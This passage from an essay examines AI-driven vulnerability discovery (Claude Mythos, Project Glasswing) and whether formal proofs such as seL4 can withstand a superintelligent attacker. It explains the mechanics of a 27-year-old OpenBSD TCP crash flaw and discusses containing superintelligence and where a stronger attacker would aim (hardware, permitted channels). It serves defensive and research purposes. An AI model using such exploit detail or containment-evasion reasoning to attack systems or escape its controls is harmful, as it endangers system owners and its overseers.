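In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain something interesting, then ran many copies at once, each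 starting from a different file. Another copy then judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and important.

The oldest flaw they described was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It concerned TCP, a protocol that numbers the data it sends so that the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, which are the ranges that haven't arrived. If a single report deleted the only gap on the list and also made OpenBSD attach a new one to the end, the machine would crash because there was nothing left to attach it to.

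To trigger both steps, the reported range has to start at a number that is no higher than the start of the gap and also higher than anything the receiver has acknowledged before. OpenBSD's checks for these conditions can both pass, although the conditions seem contradictory, because the numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around to zero. OpenBSD compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign, which gives the right answer only when they are less than $2^{31}$ apart. It also never checked that the range started at a sensible number, so an attacker could send a starting number about $2^{31}$ away from the real ones, and both comparisons would come out true.

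A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is the better guide to what an attacker would pay. This is still a small sum for a flaw that had survived since the 1990s. However, the flaw was the most serious one the runs found in OpenBSD, and it lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over.

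In the model, $a$ is the chance that an attacker can both find a flaw and exploit it, and AI systems acquired these abilities at different times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), but it could rarely exploit them. On a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits in under 1% of attempts, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, succeeded in 72% of trials (181 of 250). However, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that each trial started from a crash somebody had already found, that Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other layered protections, and that nobody outside the company had replicated the test.

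Weaker models can do part of the same work. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the security company AISLE gave eight models the piece of code that contained another of Anthropic's showcase flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight detected it. Schneier also notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. This shows that the models can recognize a flaw when someone gives them the right piece of code, but finding that code is much of the difficulty.

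### Candidates and confirmed flaws

Anthropic's largest totals for Glasswing count flaws the model reported, while much smaller ones count flaws people confirmed. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from its public dashboard, which a post on Openwall (2026) quotes. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which compares the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws.

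| What the figure counts | When | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity in open-source projects | May 2026 | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | May 2026 | 6,202 |
| Highly rated candidates that people had assessed | May 2026 | 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates that were real | May 2026 | 1,587 |
| Assessed candidates that were real and high or critical | May 2026 | 1,094 |
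| Flaws disclosed to projects | May 2026 | 1,596 |
| Disclosed flaws that projects had fixed | May 2026 | 97 |
| All findings | Nearly five months in | 26,153 |
| Findings entered in the ledger | Nearly five months in | 2,736 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | Nearly five months in | 202 |
| Fixed, according to the dashboard | Nearly five months in | 421 |

Anthropic projected from the May figures that its candidates would include nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. The projection assumes that unassessed candidates were as likely to be real flaws of that severity as the assessed ones. Carlini and colleagues describe sending the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so the assessed candidates may not be typical.

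The model also seems to overrate severity. In April, contractors working for Anthropic agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 reports, but in May, reviewers confirmed only 62% of the assessed candidates as high or critical. Among the ledger entries with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These are different sets of flaws, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the maintainers, who know best how people use their software, supported the model's ratings least.

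Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, also points out that the ledger contains more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones, which makes him doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% are real. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) accepted that the model was finding many flaws, some dangerous, but thought there was "something fishy about the data". Even so, 1,094 confirmed serious flaws is a large number, and it came from assessing fewer than a third of the highly rated candidates.

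Companies that searched their own code had similar results. In April alone, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica investigation in Techdirt's *bug hunting* stories. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He considers this typical of the industry. But "security issue" may mean anything from an outdated package to a flaw that lets an attacker in, so this count can't simply be used as $N$ in the model.

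### A controlled test on logic bugs

The best-documented flaws Mythos has found are mostly memory errors, partly because software can confirm them automatically. Logic bugs usually don't cause a crash, so tools that look for crashes miss them. Logic bugs may also be more common than memory errors. Only 8% of the flaws in NOVA's results belonged to the categories that these tools handle well.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests how well language models find bugs of this kind, which often break an unwritten rule. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers chose 21 bugs that developers had disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and the rest from two compression libraries, with three from zstd and one from Brotli.

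The researchers gave the model the source code from before the repair, but not the repair itself. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. It got credit for a bug if any input made the repaired and unrepaired programs behave differently. In the blind trials, it had to work out from the code which rule the program might be breaking, while in the informed trials the researchers told it the rule.

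They compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws and tests them. With informal correctness proofs, it tries to argue that the code is correct, without a machine-checked proof. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs, and symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs lead to which behaviour. In the last two methods, the model assisted a conventional tool. The results below are for Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview.

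| Method | Bugs found blind, of 21 | Bugs found when told the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a model's help | 0 | 2 |

In the informed symbolic-execution trial, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, but the conventional tool confirmed only two. In their scoring, the researchers assumed that a model whose input exposed a bug had understood it, but a model with 1,000 inputs might sometimes expose one by luck. Luck probably explains few of the successes, though, because fuzzing, which depends on trying many inputs, found nothing in the blind trials.

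The researchers then gave nine models the blind code-review task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have found more because their training data described the bugs. To check this, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it claimed to recall made-up bugs at about the same rate. Opus 5 and later models each recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards.

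So the newest models had seen many of the answers, but this doesn't explain all of the improvement. There were nine bugs that no model recognized, and of those Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Nine is a small sample, though, and the code might have reminded a model of a bug it didn't recall when asked.

While looking for the 21 known bugs, the models found 316 others, all in older versions of the same four projects. Developers had already fixed or knew about 189 of these, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A language model checked the bugs and removed duplicates, so the exact numbers are uncertain, and many of the bugs may be useless to an attacker. But if most are real, the four projects contained at least fifteen times as many bugs as the benchmark. About 60% of the additional bugs were already known, a far higher overlap than NOVA's. This is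 expected for older versions of well-maintained software, since other people had time to find the same bugs.

The researchers separately searched for new flaws in important software. By reviewing code, they found one in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, which is the part of a chip that checks the software loaded after it. The flaw could let Caliptra run firmware that it hadn't verified. They used the same method to find a way for a local macOS user to take ownership of certain files and gain full control of the machine. When Anthropic published the study, it reported that both flaws had been patched.

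Informal proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that checks whether a program is safe to run inside the operating system's core. They also revealed several dozen type-safety problems in the compiler for Rust, a language that programmers choose largely for its memory safety. The compiler accepted one program that read memory after freeing it, even though the program was written entirely in the supposedly safe part of Rust. Rust's maintainers were still working on a fix. Caliptra, the verifier and the compiler are all meant to prevent unsafe behavior in other software, so a flaw in any of them undermines every system that relies on it.

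### What is left after the defender's search

The discoveries of 2026 support Ruthenis on one important point, that old software hid far more flaws than its defenders knew. OpenBSD's developers cared about security, and people had examined their code for decades, yet a search that cost less than a used car found dozens of problems. Anyone who concluded in 2025 that a heavily examined program had few flaws left was overlooking how many the examiners could miss.

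But defenders can run the same tools before they release the code. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did, though they warn of a difficult transition. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Yudkowsky is sceptical. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, he asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Glasswing is a partial answer, since Anthropic gave defenders the tool before releasing it widely.

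A defender who finds a flaw first must still fix it, because $d$ is the chance that the defender *removes* the flaw. Nearly five months into Glasswing, projects had fixed between 202 and 421 flaws out of more than 26,000 findings. The Microsoft engineers in ProPublica's account were also finding bugs faster than they could patch them. Developers had a fix for the EDK II flaw by late October, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach the machines in use.

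Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. Unit 42 puts the average time to install a patch at 55 days. During that time, an attacker doesn't need to be better than the defender at finding flaws.

The logic-bug results show roughly what a stronger attacker would gain even against a defender who promptly fixes every bug they find. If a defender had searched with Opus 4.5 and repaired the five bugs it found, an attacker with Mythos 5.2 would have found at least ten of the other sixteen. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, eight would have remained, and the attacker would have found at least four of them. Anthropic released these two models within about a year of each other. A defender who searches with last year's model may therefore miss most of the bugs that this year's model can find, which fits Kokotajlo's worry about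 defenders who are even six months behind. If the defender had used Mythos 5.2 and the attacker Opus 4.5, the attacker might have found nothing.

The same study suggests how a weaker defender could win. Mythos 5 found all 21 bugs when the researchers told it the rule each program was breaking, while the stronger Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rules. Developers are in a better position than attackers to know what their program is supposed to do. If they write the rules down, a weaker model might find every bug that a stronger model could find only by guessing the rules. The experiment exaggerates this advantage, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that each program broke. A developer would have to write down hundreds of rules without knowing which ones the program breaks, and an attacker could often read the same documentation.

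Curl's record is encouraging on the same question, since Mythos, a stronger model, found only one minor vulnerability after weaker tools had already been used to check the code. But Mythos is far from superintelligent, and Stenberg's team can't tell from this result whether curl has almost no flaws left or only flaws that Mythos can't find. Settling that requires a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of certain security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

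## What a formal proof of security guarantees

A proof can show that flaws of a certain kind don't exist, and a very small program is enough to explain how.

The program keeps a list of up to ten numbers for its users in memory cells 100 to 109. Cell 99 holds a secret key, and cell 98 holds the list's length, $n$, which starts at zero. Users can ask the program to store a number $v$ or to read the number at position $i$, counting from zero.

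```
store(v):  if n < 10 then { cell[100 + n] := v;  n := n + 1 }
read(i):   if 0 <= i and i < n then return cell[100 + i]
           else return "refused"
```

The specification is that no sequence of requests makes the program return the contents of a cell outside the list or change the key.

The program checks $i$ against $n$, which helps only if $n$ is correct. If $n$ could reach 5,000, a user could read far beyond the list. The proof therefore needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every request. Here the invariant is $0 \le n \le 10$.

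1. At the start $n = 0$, so the invariant holds.
2. If $n$ is 10, a store request changes nothing. If $n$ is below 10, the program writes to cell $100 + n$, which lies between 100 and 109, so it overwrites neither the key nor the counter. It then raises $n$ by one, to at most 10.
3. A read request changes nothing.
4. The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests.
5. A read request reaches memory only if $0 \le i < n$. Since $n \le 10$, the cell it reads lies between 100 and 109.

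Suppose the programmer had forgotten to check that $i$ is at least zero. A user could then ask for position −1 and receive the key from cell 99. Trying to prove the program secure would reveal the mistake even if nobody had thought of this attack, because step 5 needs $0 \le i$ and nothing in the faulty program guarantees it.

In a machine-checked proof, each step applies a fixed rule of logic, such as "from $i < n$ and $n \le 10$, conclude $i < 10$". The proof checker compares each line with the rules, which requires no understanding of the program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the proof language Metamath that has only 300 lines of code. A person can read the whole checker, even if an AI wrote a proof that nobody could follow.

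### Where the attacker's intelligence goes

If $i$ and $v$ are 32-bit numbers, a user has about 8.6 billion possible requests at every turn. Nobody could test every sequence of even three requests, but the five-step proof covers sequences of any length.

An attacker can choose each request based on the system's earlier answers. The proof holds for every possible sequence of requests, so it covers any sequence a superintelligence might choose, including those a human hacker would not. In the earlier formula for a system's chance of survival, $(1 - a(1-d))^N$, a proof sets $d$ to 1 for flaws of this kind, so the result is 1 whatever the attacker's skill $a$.

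This reasoning depends on the model matching the real computer. The proof assumes that a cell changes only when the program writes to it, so it does not cover an attacker who can flip a bit of the counter from outside the program. The model must also match the computer's arithmetic. OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw arose because 32-bit numbers wrap around, and a proof about ordinary whole numbers would have missed it.

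### How seL4's proof works

seL4, the candidate counterexample to Ruthenis's claim, is the best-known case of such a proof for software that people use. A kernel runs with full control of the processor, so a single flaw in it can expose everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept only basic mechanisms such as running programs, passing messages and controlling access to memory. Device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs.

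In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) present what they believe is the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification. The proof connects three increasingly detailed descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, an executable specification that adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code itself.

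The scheduler, for example, picks the program to run next. The abstract specification allows it to pick any program that is ready, or to leave the processor idle. The executable specification describes a search through queues in order of priority, and the C code carries out that search with pointers and arrays. The team had to prove *refinement*, meaning that each layer permits everything the layer below it can do.

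The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the C program is in a state $s$ that corresponds to a state $\sigma$ of the specification. If the code can move from $s$ to $s'$, the specification must allow a move from $\sigma$ to some $\sigma'$ that corresponds to $s'$. If this is true of every possible step, the correspondence holds throughout a run of any length, just as the invariant does in the small program.

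In this model, programs running on the kernel can make any request and change the memory they have access to in any way, so the proof covers all users, "benign, buggy, or malicious", including a superintelligence that has taken over one of these programs. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the superintelligence can't crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop, or get past its checks with a malformed or oversized request.

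The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The specification could also be wrong, in which case the kernel would have the same errors.

Proving the kernel correct also exposed many bugs. Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. Most of these were typos, misreadings of the specification or updates that someone hadn't made everywhere they were needed, but many could crash the kernel or create a vulnerability. For example, the code tested for the wrong value when checking whether a device needed attention.

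### What happened to the interactions

A kernel is a hard case for a defender worried about interactions between parts. The parts of seL4 depend heavily on each other, which *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes as a drawback of making the kernel so small. The seL4 team dealt with this by proving more than 150 invariants, many of them about how one part of the kernel relates to another.

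Memory reuse shows what such invariants do. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must ensure that nothing still points to the old contents. Otherwise it might treat one kind of data as another, as Dullien's linked-list program did. Searching all of memory for leftover pointers would be slow, so the kernel keeps a family tree of *capabilities*, the tokens that give programs the right to use an object. If the capability for the block has no descendants, the kernel reuses the block.

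The proof shows why this one quick check is enough. Two invariants are that every object in use has a capability somewhere, and that any capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's capability. So if the block's capability has no descendants, no object in the block is in use. A third invariant, that references can be traced in both directions, rules out a forgotten pointer elsewhere in the kernel.

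The interactions did make the proof laborious. Invariants took 80% of the effort of connecting the two specifications. When the designers added a new kind of capability, they changed less than 5% of the code, but the change broke assumptions across the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. By contrast, a new system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. In seL4, then, interactions between parts added work but didn't leave openings that the team had no way to exclude. The amount of work depended mostly on how much of the rest of the kernel a change affected.

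### From correct code to isolation

A compiler can make mistakes when it translates C into the machine code that a computer runs. By 2014 the team no longer had to trust the compiler on 32-bit Arm processors, because an automatic tool proved that the machine code matched the C code. This step uses different proof software from the rest, so no single proof system checks the whole chain. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the tool works when the compiler applies moderate optimisation.

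A kernel that meets its specification could still be insecure if the specification permitted leaks, so Klein and colleagues also proved security properties of the specification. Because the code refines the specification, these properties also hold for the code.

Suppose the software company from the earlier example runs its signing server on seL4. The approval page, which faces the internet, goes in one compartment, and the signing program and its key go in another. The company's *policy* is that the approval page may send messages to the signing program but receives nothing back. An attacker then takes over the approval page completely.

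*Integrity* means that the attacker can change only what the policy lets the approval page change, which excludes the key and the signing program's code. A companion theorem shows that no series of requests to the kernel gives the attacker more rights than the policy allows. This theorem applies only if the policy doesn't let one compartment pass rights to another.

*Confidentiality* means that the attacker can't learn the key. This is harder to state because a single run doesn't show what an attacker has learned, so the proof compares the runs of two copies of the server that differ only in the key. If the approval page's compartment looks the same in both copies after every step, nothing the attacker can see there depends on the key.

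Neither theorem rules out the attacker sending false approvals through the permitted channel. To prevent that, the signing program would have to check who approved an update, and the company would want a separate proof about that program.

The team had to change the kernel before they could prove confidentiality. With the original scheduler, activity in one compartment could affect when another one ran, and an attacker could have used this to pass on information. The new scheduler gives each compartment its turn in a fixed order. The proof also requires the system to switch off all device interrupts except the timer's. It doesn't cover leaks through timing.

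The 2014 article also breaks down the labour.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proof for seL4 | 11.5 |
| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof, including changes to the kernel and earlier proofs | 3.4 |
| Proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |

Proving integrity and confidentiality took little work because the team could use the much simpler specification instead of the code. The kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a less demanding security certificate. But the proof was 200,000 lines long in 2009, about 23 for each line of C, and by 2022 the project had more than a million lines of proofs (Andronick 2022, *The seL4 Verification Journey*).

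### Which versions the proofs cover

Lyons, McLeod and colleagues released *seL4 15.0.0* on 31 March 2026. A downloaded copy of seL4 isn't necessarily verified, because the proofs apply only to particular processors and settings. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists these, and the table below adds two results missing from that list. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the machine-code proof for 64-bit RISC-V, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm were complete.

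| Processor family | Code follows specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Even within a processor family, some configurations have fewer proofs. For instance, a 32-bit Arm configuration that can host other operating systems has only the correctness proof.

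Barry (2026), of the verification company Proofcraft, described the recent 64-bit Arm results at a seL4 conference in September. One difficulty was that some data, such as the numbers a program is calculating with, can stay in the processor's registers when the kernel switches to another program, which might then read it.

The gaps matter for ordinary buyers. Most servers and desktop computers have used x86 processors, and the list includes no proof of isolation for them. No verified configuration covers the kernel's start-up or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. Nearly all modern processors have several cores, but the list includes no multicore configuration. In 2022, Proofcraft's *seL4 verification roadmap* still placed multicore at the "investigations" stage.

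### The HACMS helicopter

Attackers have also tried to break out of a compartment on seL4. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in 2012. Its teams rebuilt software for several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the programme, a DARPA "red team" of professional hackers could take over such vehicles fairly easily.

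Engineers installed seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and controls the camera. They put some of the old software in compartments instead of verifying all of it. One compartment held a copy of Linux that ran the camera. DARPA then gave the red team access to that compartment and six weeks to get from there to the rest of the aircraft. The team could do what it liked inside the compartment but failed to break out or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

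This was a much better test because the attackers started inside. If they had started outside, they might have spent the six weeks failing to get past Linux, which would have left the isolation between compartments untested. The result also gives some evidence about what the proofs didn't cover, such as whether the engineers had set up the compartments correctly.

Like any failure by human attackers, the red team's failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. For attacks that the proof covers, the proof itself is the reason to expect a stronger attacker to fail, and the red team's failure adds little. A stronger attacker would presumably concentrate on what the proof doesn't cover, such as the hardware or the messages that the camera's compartment was allowed to send.

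### Does computability theory rule this out?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such approach can contain a superintelligence, because of limits on what any computer can work out. The argument starts from the halting problem, Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

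Suppose a program called Harm could always determine whether another program would harm people. For any program $T$, we could build a new program that runs $T$ in isolation and then, if $T$ stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when $T$ stops, so running Harm on it would determine whether $T$ stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every $T$, so Harm can't exist.

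The same argument works if "harms people" becomes "reveals the key". No program can decide, for every program, whether it keeps its key secret.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers need to know about particular programs, which they can write so that a proof is possible. They don't need a method that works for arbitrary programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

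seL4 bears this out. Klein and colleagues proved that every request to the kernel finishes, which answers the halting question for that program. They also designed the kernel to make such proofs manageable. They banned several features of C that are hard to reason about, ran the kernel on a single processor, and let interrupts through only at a few chosen points.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They assume a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and conclude that methods for restricted programs can't help contain it. CSER answers that developers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but this is of little help to a defender who had no say in how the attacker was built.

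But a defender doesn't have to predict what the attacker will do. The proof shows that seL4 confines any program running on it to the memory its policy allows, even a program that can run any other program. Alfonseca and colleagues ask for a more demanding control, which stops a machine when it would cause harm and lets it act otherwise. A defender can instead block everything outside the policy, including harmless actions. This makes the system less useful but avoids the undecidable question. The attacker can still do harm in ways the policy permits, for example by sending an employee a persuasive message.

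### Is seL4 complicated enough to count?

seL4 bears on Ruthenis's claim only if it is "nontrivially complex". By the standard proposed at the start, that a kernel in real products should count, it passes. It is also not a toy that sacrifices speed for the sake of a proof. In the 2009 tests, sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code. (The team verified an optimised message path only later, which took about five person-months.) An attempt in the 1970s to verify a kernel at UCLA had produced one about ten times slower than it would otherwise have been.

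But seL4 is much smaller than a general-purpose kernel. It had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, while Linux has about 40 million lines. Much of Linux consists of drivers, and any one machine uses only a few of them, so the gap in code that must be correct on a given machine is smaller. A usable system built on seL4 still needs drivers, storage and network software, and moving these out of the kernel doesn't make them correct. An attacker who takes over the network driver can still read or alter any unencrypted traffic that passes through it. The verified kernel only keeps the attacker from spreading to other compartments.

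seL4 is a counterexample to the strict universal claim under a threat model where the attacker controls software running on the kernel and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. People wrote the proof without help from modern AI. seL4 is not a counterexample for systems with the features of Linux, where users expect the whole system to keep working under attack.

Isolation alone can still be valuable at large scale. In 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a formally verified component that separates the virtual machines on its newest servers. If an attacker exploits flaws in one customer's software, this component should keep the attacker from reaching other customers on the same server.

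### The case for proving everything

Some people in online debates about AI risk call systems like seL4 unhackable. The word is misleading, because careful defenders of this view exclude attacks on the hardware. They reason that every vulnerability is a mistake somebody made, so people can build systems that have none. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all software must have flaws.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof much further. In their plan, AI systems would write programs along with proofs that they are safe, and hardware would run a program only after checking its proof. AI would never be allowed to write the checker, and people would keep control of the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then cover the chips that run advanced AI. They expect that the programs allowed to run would generally not be neural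 networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily. Instead, AI would help turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code.

Tegmark and Omohundro's central point is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is correct, and it is why people with a sound proof checker could use proofs from an AI they don't trust. But a proof shows only that something is impossible in a model of the system, and an attacker acts on physical machines. They recognise this, so they also call for provably secure hardware and for proofs that a device would detect any physical tampering. Nobody has built such hardware to the standard they describe.

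They also argue that only a proof is enough. Any computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it keeps a safety property, there must be some way to violate that property, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right for a fully described machine, because in principle one could check every state. The argument is a strong reason to want a proof, but a system may still be secure even if nobody has *found* one.

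The proposal is least convincing when it claims that specifying what to prove is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But the seL4 team needed a model with eight kinds of access right to describe what may affect what inside one small kernel, and proving confidentiality revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on that kernel for years.

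## What a proof takes for granted in its specification and tools

Every machine-checked proof about a program has the form "if these assumptions hold, the program meets its specification". Hardware aside, these proofs depend on five main assumptions, each of which has failed at least once.

1. *The specification says what its authors meant.* Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, describe a mistake in Chapar, a research database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Its developers wanted to check that anyone who sees a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. Their check tested whether the post was empty, not whether the photo was missing. By then the program had already read the post, so the check could never fail.
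2. *The model of the environment is right.* Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network. Its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so a second copy of an old update could overwrite a newer one.
3. *The compiler preserves the program's meaning.* Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found that the C compiler in one release of Ubuntu Linux translated a short function so that 1 came out greater than 255.
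4. *The unverified glue code behaves.* Glue code connects the verified part of a program to the network, the disk and the user. In Verdi, another system that Fonseca and colleagues studied, it used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't treat them differently when a user typed them as data. A user could therefore hide a second command inside the first.
5. *The proof checker is sound*, meaning that it never accepts a false theorem. In July 2026, the developers of Lean, a popular proof system, fixed a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem past the checker, according to release notes from Lean (2026).

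### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied Chapar, Verdi and a third system, IronFleet. All three coordinate several servers that must give consistent answers even when messages arrive late or, in some cases, a server crashes. Protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right.

The researchers read the source code and documentation, and ran the servers with a tool that reordered and duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for known bugs from unverified systems. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols.

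| System | Bugs in glue code | Bugs in the specification | Bugs in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They found no bugs in the protocols themselves. For comparison, they sampled 555 confirmed bugs from one year of reports on four unverified systems. Twelve of those were protocol bugs, and every system had at least one. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users to report problems.

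Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it, which rarely happens by accident.

One bug involved a function generated from verified code. When a Verdi server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was trying to help it catch up. The proof was still correct, since it didn't cover memory use or whether the servers would keep running. But a recovering server could crash the others one after another, which would be enough for an attacker who wants to shut the service down.

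IronFleet's specification bug is debatable. The servers recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank that relied on the proof could have made the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. The specification was adequate for them because they knew what it left out, but a customer might not know.

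### The proved and unproved parts of a compiler

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They built each program with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

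CompCert is an optimising C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its front end that made it produce wrong code. The proof didn't cover the front end, which is the part that first processes the C program. One bug made CompCert mishandle a comparison of −1 with a value of 0 or 1.

Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits of an instruction, so CompCert could generate instructions that don't exist. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected these instructions, so nobody got a faulty program.

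Testers found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, where optimisation happens, after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs there. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover some of the front-end code where they had found bugs.

A test in 2026 had a similar result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked the program over a weekend with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified.

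It also found a flaw in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$. If a file specified an $n$ close to $2^{64}$, the sum wrapped around, and the runtime reserved about 23 bytes before trying to read far more into them. A similar arithmetic mistake caused OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw, but this one was in code that a formally verified program depended on.

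One of lean-zip's main theorems also guarantees less than someone who saw only that theorem might expect. If $C$ compresses and $D$ decompresses, the theorem is that $D(C(x)) = x$ for any data $x$ smaller than a gigabyte. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this, even though they don't compress anything. The theorem also doesn't cover a file that an attacker wrote by hand, because $C$ might never produce such a file. lean-zip doesn't rely on this theorem alone, since it has other proofs about the compression format.

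### A secret message that leaks

The same thing can happen with a proof of secrecy. Suppose the company that signs software updates has a second server, which answers "yes" or "no" when the first asks whether to sign. The company wants to keep the answers secret from an eavesdropper who can see the traffic between the servers.

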